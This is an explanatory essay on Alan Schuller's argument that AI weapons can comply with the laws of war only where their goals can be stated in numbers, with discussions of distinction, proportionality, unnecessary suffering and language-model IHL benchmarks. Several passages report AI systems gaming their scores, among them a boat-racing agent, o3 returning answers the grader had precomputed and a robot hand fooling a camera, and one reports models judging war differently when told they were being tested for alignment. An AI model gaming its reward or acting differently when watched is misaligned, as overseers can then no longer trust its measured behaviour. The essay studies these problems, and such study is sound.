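# Alan Schuller on turning the laws of war into numerical goals for AI weapons

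## Who is Alan Schuller, and who decides to kill when a machine fires?

Alan L. Schuller is an American military lawyer who has written about whether autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. IHL, also called the law of war, governs how parties fight in an armed conflict. In his article *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019), published when he was a lieutenant colonel in the US Marine Corps, Schuller argued that whether a weapon can comply with IHL depends in part on whether people can state its goals in numbers. This argument grew out of a position he had taken two years earlier on the more basic question of who has decided to kill when a machine fires with nobody at the trigger.

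Schuller served in the US military as an artillery officer and then as a judge advocate, or military lawyer. The Georgetown Center on National Security and the Law's profile *Alan Schuller* lists three deployments as legal adviser to Marine units: to Afghanistan in 2010, in support of operations in Africa in 2013, and with the 24th Marine Expeditionary Unit in 2014. By 2017 he was associate director of the Stockton Center for the Study of International Law at the US Naval War College, where a team of officers and civilian professors had just finished a research project on autonomous weapons. The profile's heading now lists him as an international law attorney at the Missile Defense Agency, part of the US Defense Department, but its text still places him at the Stockton Center. The 2019 article appears to be his last publication on AI.

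Schuller assumes that advanced militaries will build these weapons. He opens the 2019 article by predicting that forces unable to act faster than a human being will lose to an enemy of roughly equal strength. He wants to know which of the weapons a lawyer could approve.

### The rules a weapon has to satisfy

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows parties to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under the treaty, "Attacks shall be limited strictly to military objectives", and an object counts as one if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and its destruction offers a "definite military advantage". For example, a gunner may shell an ammunition depot but not a market.

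Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Schuller thinks most military leaders would agree, for example, that nobody may bomb an orphanage to kill one enemy foot soldier on its roof.

Attackers must also take precautions. The lawyer Shin-Shin Hua, whose article *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) examines Schuller's work closely, treats the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects as the core of these precautions. Attackers only have to do what is feasible, and Hua finds little guidance on what the duty requires in detail. In a clear case, an officer who cannot tell whether the people beside a bridge are fighters has to try to find out before firing.

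IHL also gives combatants some protection. It forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning suffering beyond what military purposes require, and it forbids using a lawful weapon with intent to cause such suffering. In a 1995 protocol, for example, states banned lasers built to blind people permanently.

A weapons review is the legal check of a new weapon before a military fields it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state must determine whether the weapon's use would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited". The United States has not ratified the protocol but also reviews its weapons. Schuller says the reviewing lawyer first asks whether the weapon is illegal in itself and, if it is not, whether a commander could reasonably use it within the law. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), the law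 of war scholar Michael Schmitt explains that a rifle is lawful even though a soldier can use it unlawfully, by shooting a civilian, while biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which examines US practice, the reviewer can ask for corrections to a weapon that fails and can consider whether its users need special training or rules of engagement.

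Lawyers reviewing a weapon therefore have to predict what it will do. This is easy for a rifle, which does nothing until somebody aims it. It is harder for a weapon that finds its own targets, and harder still if the weapon's software keeps changing after the review.

### Why Schuller holds that machines do not decide

Schuller set out his position twice in 2017, at length in "At the Crossroads of Control", an article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, and briefly in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill*, a post for the law and security website Just Security. The post begins by comparing weapons that kill at increasing distances from the person using them. A soldier who bayonets an enemy carries out the decision to kill most directly. Torpedoes, cruise missiles and air-to-air missiles that fly over the horizon are farther removed, but anyone can still trace the death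 to a person who chose it. Schuller then imagines an unmanned submarine whose commanders have authorized it to attack hostile warships after days, weeks or even months without human contact. Its software learns during the mission to identify targets more accurately.

People gave the submarine a goal and some latitude in reaching it, and Schuller argues that when it selects a ship to sink within that latitude, it carries out their decision. In his view, even advanced machines decide nothing "in the human sense". This is why the title of the 2019 article uses the verb "effect", since to effect a decision is to bring it about. In AI, such a goal often takes the form of an objective function, the quantity that a system is built or trained to maximize or minimize. That quantity might be minutes of travel for a route planner, or the number of enemy submarines destroyed for a weapon.

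As Schuller reads IHL, people have a duty to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they cannot pass that duty to a machine, however sophisticated. His argument depends on this duty, so I doubt it matters much that, in ordinary speech, the submarine makes a decision of some kind when it picks one ship over another and no person has either in mind.

People can neglect the decision to kill, however. Schuller calls this functional delegation, which means giving a machine so much latitude that people no longer reasonably control the decision. People have then stopped deciding, because they have fielded a weapon whose killing they cannot foresee, but the machine has not become a decision-maker. Schuller considers this unlawful because a weapon with unpredictable effects is indiscriminate. He says this rule applies to any weapon, so functional delegation adds no new prohibition to the law. The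 term is useful because it directs attention to when people designed, approved or launched the weapon, rather than to when it fires and there may be no person to question.

Hua, drawing on the 2017 article, uses a standard military model of decision-making to locate the problem more exactly. In this model, a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. Machines have long done much of the observing, and they carry out the strike once a person has picked the target. Neither raises much legal difficulty. The link between a human decision and a death weakens when software takes over orienting and deciding, the stages that involve weighing sensor data and choosing among courses of action.

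### Reasonable predictability

Schuller's test of lawfulness is whether people can reasonably predict that a weapon will comply with international humanitarian law. This test follows if the wrong lies in fielding a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee. Reviewers have to ask how confidently they can establish in advance that the weapon will kill the people, or the classes of people, its users intend to kill.

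Hua reports Schuller's reasons for choosing reasonable predictability over a stricter or looser standard. Near-certainty is out of reach because the software is complex and battlefields are chaotic. Even in fairly stable surroundings, preparing a learning system for every eventuality could require an impossibly large set of training data. A looser standard would encourage operators to blame their violations on a malfunctioning computer. IHL already holds human commanders to a standard of reasonableness, so states know it and might accept it. In 2019 Schuller left policymakers and lawyers to decide together what level of performance counts as reasonable.

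The test covers only legally relevant behavior. A submarine may take a route its designers never imagined, as long as they can foresee what sort of vessel it will attack. This freedom is important to the military case for such weapons, because a machine that surprises the enemy is more useful.

The most disputed part of Schuller's position is that nobody has to approve an attack shortly before it happens, and that people can lawfully control a weapon through its programming alone. In the Just Security post, he argues that IHL doesn't require such approval and that a country could lose a war by requiring it. He mentions reports that China was developing unmanned systems that could attack a US aircraft carrier group in swarms. A commander who had to approve each shot at each incoming craft might be too slow to stop the attack.

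Other writers want people more closely involved in attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, in a 2016 briefing paper for United Nations talks on these weapons, proposed that a person should make a legal judgment about each attack, so that no weapon could move from one attack to the next by itself. Peter Margulies would let a weapon act alone where it does the job at least as well as people would, but would keep a human override. David Akerson goes further and argues that autonomy breaches the duty of constant care, because the force that owes the care can no longer exercise it. Hua discusses all of them and concludes that it is far from clear that the law requires any minimum of human control. Hua accepts Schuller's test as a minimum standard but finds it incomplete. Schuller's first reason is therefore a defensible reading of the law, though not a settled one.

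Schuller disagrees with Roff and Moyes less than it seems. Roff and Moyes worry that the farther people are from the battlefield, in space or in time, the less they know about where the weapon will be used, until they can predict hardly anything. Because this is a worry about prediction, Schuller would have to share it. They disagree about how well people can foresee a weapon's effects from far off, which surely differs between a submarine in the deep ocean and a robot in a crowded city. This favors judging weapons one by one, as Schuller wants. It also means that his test could be quite strict in practice. If nobody can make a sound forecast a month ahead, the weapon fails the test unless someone shortens that interval.

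### What makes a weapon predictable

Schuller divides the things people give a weapon into capabilities and authorities. Capabilities are physical and include the vehicle, the sensors, the type of weapon it carries, and the ability to loiter in an area. Authorities are what the software permits. They range from traditional deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way, to a deep neural network that keeps learning in the field. (A neural network is a program that learns its behavior from data instead of following steps a programmer wrote out.) Schuller argues in 2019 that the legal question depends on the exact combination of capabilities and authorities, not on the amount of either.

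His example in the post is the anti-tank land mine. Its capabilities are limited, since it cannot move and has one explosive charge. Its authority is to explode under something as heavy as a vehicle. The mine can lie in the ground for a very long time with nobody near it, but it is not inherently indiscriminate, because the people who laid it can say what class of thing it will destroy. If a long gap between the human act and the explosion were enough to make a weapon unlawful, the mine would be unlawful.

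The example supports his point about timing, but it is a little weaker than it seems because a loaded farm truck may be heavy enough to set off the same fuse. People can predict from the device alone that it will destroy heavy vehicles. Whether those will be enemy vehicles depends on where the mine lies and who drives there, and traffic can change over the months. A sound prediction therefore has to be about a weapon in a particular place and period, and somebody has to keep it up to date.

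Schuller then imagines a mine that learns to recognize military targets better, and suggests that the learning could make it more lawful than an ordinary mine. That would be true if the learning only improved recognition, but learning in the ground also changes the software that the lawyers reviewed, and they would need some reason to expect the changes to be improvements. A mine with a single charge in a fixed spot can destroy one vehicle by mistake, while the same software in a submarine with many torpedoes and months of endurance could repeat its mistake against ship after ship before anybody noticed. Designers who cannot make the software more predictable can still shorten the patrol, load fewer torpedoes or switch off the learning at launch. Schuller calls for technical work on limits to both capabilities and authorities.

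Such limits reduce the damage a weapon can do, but they don't ensure that it will pursue the aim its commander had in mind. Near the end of the post, Schuller raises but does not solve the problem of how a learning weapon would carry out a mission-type order, in which a commander states the purpose and leaves the means to the subordinate. A human officer uses training and common sense to fill in what the order leaves out, and knows without being told that some ways of taking a hill are unacceptable. A machine has only the goal people wrote for it and the limits they thought to add. To predict what it will do with that goal, people first need to know what kind of goal a machine can reliably carry out.

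## Why would a weapon's goals have to be put into numbers?

Schuller's answer is that AI needs goals whose attainment people can describe in numbers. He calls these numerically quantifiable goals, and in the 2019 article he gets from them to a conclusion about IHL in five steps:

1. Lawyers judge a weapon by its effects and care less about the process that produces them.
2. The weapon must meet a rational and objective standard, somewhere between human performance and perfection.
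3. There is "no such thing as subjective AI", because computers have no values or judgment of their own.
4. For at least the foreseeable future, AI needs its standards in numbers.
5. Whether an AI-enabled weapon can comply with IHL therefore depends in part on whether people can describe its task in that way.

Schuller uses "objective standard" to mean one that rests on measurable facts, not personal opinion. He sets it above human performance because few people would be satisfied with a machine that only matched soldiers at their worst. Applying this standard already requires some counting. If experienced crews misidentify 4 contacts in 100, for example, a reviewer needs that figure and the weapon's own error rate to tell whether the weapon does better.

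Schuller's remark about subjective AI is about the nature of machines. A program that finds you the ideal coffee shop doesn't care about you, and he says an AI values its goals no more than a sewing machine values the clothes. He accepts that the people who set the goals may build their own value judgments into them. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the goals have to be numerical. A machine with no values could still follow a standard written in words if engineers found a way to make it respond to words roughly as people do.

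The claim that AI needs numbers therefore needs its own evidence, which is thin. Schuller's footnote cites a January 26, 2018 interview with unnamed machine learning experts at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. The claim therefore describes engineering at the time, and later engineering can overturn it. A chapter in Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues' *Responsible AI for Security Applications and in Armed Conflict* (2022) contains a similar premise, that programmers can code any purpose they can express numerically. That premise makes numbers sufficient for getting a machine to do what people want, while Schuller says only that they are necessary.

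He also disagrees with those who think a machine can't apply the law. According to a 2022 workshop paper by Kwik et al., these doubters usually point to the many subjective variables in IHL decisions, which they think only people can assess in practice. Schuller thinks an objective standard is possible even for a word like "excessive", but that people can't agree where to draw the line. Until now they hardly had to, because armies left the matter to commanders and rarely second-guessed them.

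### When the number improves and the goal does not

In Schuller's simplest example, a program ordered "Do not kill more than five civilians" has something to count, while one ordered "Do the right thing" does not. He sets aside the problem of how the program would tell who is a civilian. Engineers could choose countable things that tend to go with doing right, but these would be proxies, which stand in for a goal nobody can measure. Schuller accepts that proxies may be good enough for some tasks.

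Schuller's longer example is about search engines. Google and YouTube have the same parent company, but Google's engineers want to find the page that best matches a query, while YouTube's want people to keep clicking on videos. Google can measure success by checking whether the user clicked on the first result, and YouTube can measure it by counting clicks.

Schuller then supposes that YouTube's management asks for the videos a user "should" see. Management would have to decide whether someone who searches for "white power forever" should be shown extremist videos that match the search or films meant to counter xenophobia. Even after that decision, the engineers would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded. They could look for a fall in searches for the phrase, but Schuller finds this unsatisfying because fewer searches would not mean the underlying social problem had gone away.

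Suppose searches for the phrase fall from 1,000 a day to 400 because 600 people have switched to a code word. The proxy has improved by 60% without any progress toward the goal. Google's measure has some of the same weakness, because a misleading headline in first place also attracts clicks, though Schuller treats the measure as unproblematic.

Schuller rejects the idea of avoiding the problem by using AI weapons only where success is easy to count. He considers it too simple, because a weapon that handled only easily counted factors might lose the speed and surprise that make it worth having.

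Proxies become less reliable when a system optimizes them. Clicks may be a fair sign of a good search result as long as nobody is trying to produce clicks. Optimizing a number favors anything that raises it, including things that don't serve the goal. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

Schuller cites the best-known early case, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in their 2016 OpenAI post *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. They trained a program to play a boat-racing game using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts toward those that raise its score. Human players try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared.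 Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

Much more capable systems do this too. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it instead found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned that. On another set of tasks the rate was below 1%. METR thought this was probably because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the first set but often could not in the second.

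A learning weapon could go wrong in the same way if its designers chose the wrong number to represent their goal. If its score counts destroyed vehicles, for example, the weapon can gain points by firing at wrecks that its sensors still register as vehicles.

### Learning from people's comparisons

When Schuller went to OpenAI in 2018, researchers there had already found a way to train a system toward a goal that nobody had written as a formula. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had published it in 2017. People watch two short clips of the system's behavior and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score, r, that accounts for their choices. The formula that links scores to choices is

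P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))

Here P is the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B, and e is a constant of about 2.718. If A scores 1.1 more than B, e^-1.1 is about 0.33 and P is 1/1.33, or about 75%. P is 50% when the scores are equal and about 90% when A scores 2.2 more. Engineers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. They then train the system to behave in ways that score highly. Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers later used the same method to train chatbots.

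For a weapon, officers and lawyers could compare pairs of simulated attacks, so nobody would need to write a formula for excessive harm. With time to study each case, they might judge it better than a soldier under fire would, which would help the weapon meet a standard above ordinary human performance.

However, the formula uses only the gap between two attacks' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The officers' choices would therefore rank attacks without showing which are lawful, and officers could prefer A to B even if both are war crimes. Engineers could also ask directly whether each attack is lawful, but then somebody would have to draw the line that Schuller says people cannot agree on.

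A 75% preference is also ambiguous. The score could mean that every officer favors A three times in four, or that three officers in four always favor A and the fourth always objects. A lawyer asking what a reasonable commander would do may want to know which it is, and can't tell from the score.

Training still optimizes a number, which now comes from people's judgments. In 2017, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The people comparing clips of the robot had rewarded what they could see. Similarly, officers who rate attacks from drone video could train a weapon to cause harm that the video doesn't show.

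### Principles in words

Developers now also guide AI models with written principles. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) describes one such method, constitutional AI. A model drafts answers, criticizes and revises them using a list of principles, and then learns from the revisions. This greatly reduces the need for people to label examples of harmful behavior.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, comes close to an order to do the right thing. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built on five values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people in making their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation, while staying faithful to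 human intent and oversight. It has also kept fixed limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), limiting harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries as well as weighing an action's foreseeable consequences.

Schuller wrote that "we cannot tell an AI" to do the right thing. People can now tell a language model to do this, and it will often respond in a way that most of them would accept. But training still requires numbers. Software adjusts the model's internal settings to raise or lower a number, such as its error in predicting a good answer, a reward model's score, or a grade for how well it follows written principles. The principles shape the model's habits through that grade.

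Schuller's claim about numbers therefore still holds for training, but lawyers no longer have to put the legal standard itself into numbers. They can judge cases or write principles, and the number can measure how closely the machine follows them. The proxy problem remains, but in a different form. The people who build a weapon now have to ask whether the judgments they collected, rather than a formula, reflect the law, and whether the machine will extend those judgments sensibly to cases nobody judged.

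The second question is harder, as the Model Spec illustrates. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Training a weapon on the orphanage with one enemy soldier on its roof would have the same defect, because nearly everyone agrees about that case and the weapon would learn little about the disputed ones. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document and that it is looking for better training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

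### How language models do on the laws of war

If lawyers judge weapons by their effects, they should care more about how a machine behaves than about how it learned the law. Since 2025, several groups have tested general-purpose language models on international humanitarian law. The models tested were not weapons, but armed forces are considering such models for planning and advice.

Mavi and colleagues tested whether models refuse openly unlawful requests. They wrote 322 such requests, based on the 161 rules of customary IHL identified by the International Committee of the Red Cross. One asked how to disguise combatants as civilians. Eight models refused between 88.8% and 100% of the requests, though more complex ones, which used technical language or asked for code, exposed weaknesses.

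*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. Average scores ran from 81.1% to 95.4%. In one sample question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the civilian harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can get this right by recognizing the rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

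Models can score much lower when they have to reason through a case. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenarios from human rights law, a neighboring field, annotated by lawyers and other professionals. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, where 1 would be perfect.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, each between six fictional nations controlled by the same AI model. Over 14 turns, the model chose from 30 possible actions, including strikes on hospitals, refugee camps and other civilian targets. At least one such strike occurred in 16.7% of the runs with Google's Gemini-2.5 and in 66.7% of those with Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

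OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, took three of these tests. It averaged 95.4% on the multiple-choice questions and refused 98.8% of the unlawful requests, but it struck a civilian target in about a third of its simulated conflicts. It averaged 1.5 civilian strikes per conflict, or about 0.6% of the 252 actions in each conflict if every nation used its full allowance of three per turn. A reviewer could pass or fail the same model depending on which of these numbers they used.

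A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that all 20 models in an experiment became less willing to start a war when the researchers told them the test concerned alignment (roughly, whether an AI acts as people want it to), even though the strategic facts were the same. The paper doesn't conclude that any model was being deceptive, but a weapons reviewer needs to know how a system behaves when nobody has mentioned a test.

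In *WARBENCH*, the most demanding of these IHL tests, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a course of action in 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied with IHL in 92.0% of the decisions that raised a legal constraint, and Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B in 31.0%. When they compressed the small model further, its rate fell to 7.5%. This is a problem for a weapon that has to work out of contact, like the submarine, because it must carry its software and the hardware to run it.

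Models mostly broke the law because they had overlooked a legal constraint, and more cautious models were not reliably more compliant. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had more than twice the refusal rate of Claude Opus 4.6, but it followed the law less often when it did answer.

Li and colleagues needed a way to score these answers, so three experts in military law broke each legal principle into a checklist. Three language models then applied the checklists by majority vote. These three were also among the nine models being tested, which is a reason for some caution about the rankings. For proportionality, the checklist compares the expected military advantage with the expected civilian harm, drawing on past cases. The models could answer without a numerical definition of proportionality, but the experts had to break the rule into items a program could check before anyone could measure how often the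 models were right.

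## Which rules of war can be put into numbers?

Schuller tests his argument on two imaginary weapons, each paired with one rule of international humanitarian law. He thinks a machine could apply the rule of distinction fairly well, at least under the sea, but could not judge unnecessary suffering.

### The submarine hunter

Schuller's first example is an uncrewed submarine that hunts enemy submarines during a war between states. For each contact, meaning anything its sensors have detected but not yet identified, the software combines intercepted signals, underwater sound and how the contact maneuvers. It rules out sea life and friendly vessels, then calculates a percentage certainty that the contact is an enemy submarine. If the percentage is above a cut-off set by people, the weapon attacks. Hard rules, limits the system may not cross whatever its goal, can still stop the attack, for example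 if the enemy submarine is in a harbor or close to an unidentified vessel.

The harbor rule is the more dependable of these two hard rules, because the weapon can obey it with a chart and its own position. To obey the other rule, the weapon has to detect the unidentified vessel, and somebody has to decide how many meters count as close.

Schuller argues that keeping a crew aboard, or at least in contact, to override mistakes, as some people would want, would remove much of the weapon's advantage. People make noise, need air and supplies, and limit how deep a submarine can dive, while a machine that sends no messages is harder to hear. He accepts that such a weapon might never leave port except in a war between states.

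Schuller argues that distinction is easier in the deep sea than in a city, partly because few civilians are there, so a mistake is less likely to kill one. He adds that a machine can interpret signals and sounds more easily than the clues in a crowded street, where it has to tell a fighter from the civilian next to him, and the fighter may be trying to look like a civilian.

The scarcity of civilians seems the stronger reason, because it holds even if the software is no better at sea than on land. Some mistakes would still do harm, though, because neutral countries also have submarines. Sinking one would kill a crew who had no part in the war and might bring their country into it.

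### What the percentage leaves out

Suppose the hunter meets 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are enemy submarines. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It flags 95% of the enemies and 1% of everything else. That is 19 enemies and about 10 other contacts, so only 66% of the contacts it flags are enemies. If 200 of the 1,000 contacts were enemies, the same weapon would flag 190 of them and 8 other contacts, so 96% of the contacts it flagged would be enemies.

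The general formula is

P(enemy, given a flag) = hb/(hb + f(1 - b))

Here b is the share of contacts that are enemies, h is the share of enemies the system flags, and f is the share of other contacts it flags. The engineers can measure h and f in trials, but b depends on the war.

A well-designed system would use b to calculate its percentage, but somebody has to supply the value. If engineers trained the software on exercises in which half the contacts were enemies, it would report 99% certainty for a flag that has a 66% chance of being correct. The right value also changes as the war goes on. Once the hunter has sunk 180 of the 200 enemies, 20 remain among 820 contacts, and only about 70% of its flags are correct. Lawyers who approve the weapon in peacetime therefore need a forecast of how many enemy submarines it will meet.

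People then have to choose the cut-off. Suppose they value sinking an enemy submarine at 1, sinking the wrong vessel at -9, and holding fire at 0. If p is the probability that the contact is an enemy submarine, the expected value of attacking is p - 9(1 - p). This is positive only when p is above 0.9, so the cut-off is 90%. More generally, if they value sinking the wrong vessel at -k, the cut-off is k/(k + 1), which is 75% when k is 3 and 99% when k is 99.

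With a 90% threshold, the hunter may attack in the sea with 200 enemies but should hold its fire in the sea with 20. Engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.2% for its flags to meet the threshold there.

The figure of nine depends on how people weigh destroying an enemy submarine against the lives of a neutral crew and the risk of a wider war, so no sensor can supply it. It also averages over very different mistakes, since firing at a whale wastes a torpedo and firing at a neutral submarine may kill a hundred people. Schuller says that people set the cut-off, but he also calls distinction a "binary" challenge. That is true only of what the contact is, because whether 90% certainty is enough to fire on it is a value judgment.

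### Is distinction a yes-or-no fact?

On land, a person's status can also be in dispute. Schuller thinks distinction is binary there too, complicated only by cluttered surroundings and ambiguous behavior. However, Additional Protocol I also protects enemy fighters who clearly express an intent to surrender and those too badly wounded to defend themselves. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a person's status can change within seconds.

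Critics such as the philosopher Robert Sparrow argue that sorting these people often means judging their intentions, which machines cannot do. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the law requires less. Fighters who want to surrender must make that clear, for instance by laying down their arms and raising their hands, and machines can recognize such gestures.

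A wound alone does not protect a soldier either, because a badly wounded soldier may still be shooting. Wood adds that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the person in front of him, while the pilot of a fast jet cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. Wood would set the standard for an autonomous weapon in the same way, according to its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

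An awkward consequence of this argument is that an army would owe wounded soldiers less if it bought cheaper weapons with worse cameras. Civilians have some protection against this, because attackers must choose their weapons with a view to minimizing civilian harm. That duty, as Wood quotes it, doesn't cover wounded soldiers, although Wood does say that attackers must determine their status as far as they can.

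Civilians who join the fighting are the hardest case. Software may recognize a rifle pointed at somebody, but Wood concedes that it is hard to detect a lookout, or a person using a mobile phone to direct mortar fire. A cautious program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. That is sensible, but deciding what counts as direct participation is partly a legal judgment. If a man phones his cousin in a militia to warn him that soldiers are coming, two lawyers could hear the whole call and still disagree about whether he has taken a direct part in the fighting.

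The submarine hunter avoids most of these problems, but perhaps not the problem of surrender. Ships can signal surrender by lowering their flags, which a submerged submarine cannot do. Schuller doesn't discuss an enemy submarine that surfaces to give up. A hard rule against attacking surfaced submarines would protect its crew, but it would also let some other submarines escape.

### How reliable does the weapon have to be?

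Wood argues that the rule of distinction does not imply a fixed level of accuracy, because it governs attacks, not weapons. A bomb cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, but dropping one on a military target is still lawful if the attackers meet the other rules.

Wood imagines an enemy command center important enough to justify killing the five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law allows the attacker to use the drone, and that choosing the bomb would break the law.

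One objection is that the drone picks out each civilian it shoots, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood answers that only people carry out attacks, so the commander directs the attack at the command center and the drone merely executes a process. This is close to Schuller's view that machines carry out human decisions. Wood's answer is fairly convincing when the target is a single military building and the alternative is a bomb. If the commander sent the same drone to search a district for armed men, it would be much less clear that the attack was directed at a specific military objective, as the treaty requires.

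In an earlier article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Wood rejects scoring a weapon's reliability from 0 to 1. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out. Some missiles home in on the strongest radio source in their path and will predictably hit a civilian radar station if somebody fires them near one. Wood blames the user for that rather than the missile.

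The submarine figures support this argument, since the same weapon was right 66% of the time in one sea and 96% in another. But they also mean that reviewers need error rates for each kind of place and an estimate of who will be there, not just a single score. The importance of context, which Wood uses to argue against blanket bans on autonomous weapons, is an equally good argument against blanket approval.

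### Surrender Bot

Schuller's second weapon is a robot that enters enemy-held buildings ahead of the troops. It carries a laser that can cut through body armor. It learns, first in a laboratory and then in battle, how best to use the laser to make enemies surrender. Its owners want to kill as few enemy soldiers as they can, partly to make reconciliation easier after the war. The owners don't know in advance whom the robot will target or where on the body it will aim.

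The robot works very well. It usually kills leaders first. Sometimes it cuts off a soldier's legs, and sometimes it kills at once with a shot to the forehead. It also deliberately wounds some soldiers so that their screams persuade others nearby to give up. Hard rules stop it from attacking anyone who has surrendered or is wounded. (The ban on attacking the wounded is stricter than the law, which allows attacks on wounded soldiers who keep fighting.)

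Schuller thinks the software could not judge when the suffering it causes becomes unnecessary. He uses two examples to show how people disagree about this. A soldier who twists a bayonet after stabbing an enemy causes more pain but also makes the wound more likely to kill, and she may lawfully keep attacking until the enemy is dead or out of the fight. White phosphorus shells cause horrible burns, but they are very good at destroying fuel depots when mixed with high explosive. The amount of suffering alone does not determine whether it is justified. Schuller considers suffering even harder to quantify than proportionality because there is no established benchmark to weigh it against.

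In 1996, the International Court of Justice described unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives" (quoted in Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, *New wars, new weapons?*, 2002). On this definition, lawyers can compare the harm done with the harm that other ways of reaching the same objective would cause.

Surrender Bot might help with the comparison, since it learns how well each tactic works. Suppose, again with invented figures, that severing a leg brings surrender 90% of the time and destroying the soldier's rifle brings it 85% of the time. Destroying the rifle causes far less suffering but is slightly less effective, and under the court's definition it's unclear whether a difference of 5 percentage points makes the loss of a leg unavoidable. People still have to make that choice, though the numbers make it much clearer than it was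 for the soldier with the bayonet.

### Hard rules or discretion

The designers of Surrender Bot face a dilemma, according to Schuller. They could restrict it so that it either kills instantly or waits. This seems to avoid the problem of suffering, but it gives up the speed and surprise of a learning system, and the robot would probably kill more people than necessary. Or they could give it wide discretion and forbid particular acts. The law already bans blinding, but programmers and lawyers would also have to consider injuries to kneecaps, genitals and everything else they could think of. The robot has no sense of decency, so it could still do anything they forgot to forbid. It might learn to shoot the weapons out of soldiers' hands, which would be ideal, or it might learn to slice small pieces off their bodies or lobotomize them.

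Schuller is right that wide discretion is dangerous, because a system may maximize the number it was given in ways its designers didn't intend. But his own test allows a weapon to surprise its users in ways that don't matter legally, so designers have more options than he suggests. They could let the robot choose its route, its timing and the order in which it enters rooms, but allow it only a short list of ways to use the laser. If they switched off its learning before deployment, lawyers could also study what it had learned. The robot would lose some military value, but probably much less than if it could only kill or wait.

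### Does the rule apply to each shot?

Schuller sets aside whether Surrender Bot is unlawful by its nature and concentrates on a second part of the rule. He reads this part as forbidding the use of a lawful weapon in a way intended to cause unnecessary suffering. Additional Protocol I only partly supports this reading. It prohibits weapons and "methods of warfare of a nature to cause" such suffering, but this wording doesn't mention intention.

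The idea of intention may come partly from a translation. McClelland (2003) notes in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* that the English version of a 1907 treaty banned arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". The authentic text was in French, and the 1977 wording, "of a nature to cause", is considered closer to it.

Schuller's reading still has some basis, because the prohibition covers methods as well as weapons. Daoust and colleagues say that a method of warfare usually means how weapons are used. Wounding one soldier so that his screams will make others surrender could therefore be an unlawful method, even if the laser itself is lawful. The case would be difficult because the pain produces the surrender, rather than being merely a by-product of the attack.

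But lawyers can examine a method before anybody uses it. If they decide this one is unlawful, they can have it programmed out, so the robot never has to judge suffering for itself. They cannot do this for methods the robot invents later, in battle. That is a good reason to reject Surrender Bot as Schuller describes it, but the problem is that nobody can predict what it will do, which his test of reasonable predictability already covers. The problem would remain even if suffering were easy to measure.

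### When the Red Cross tried to measure suffering

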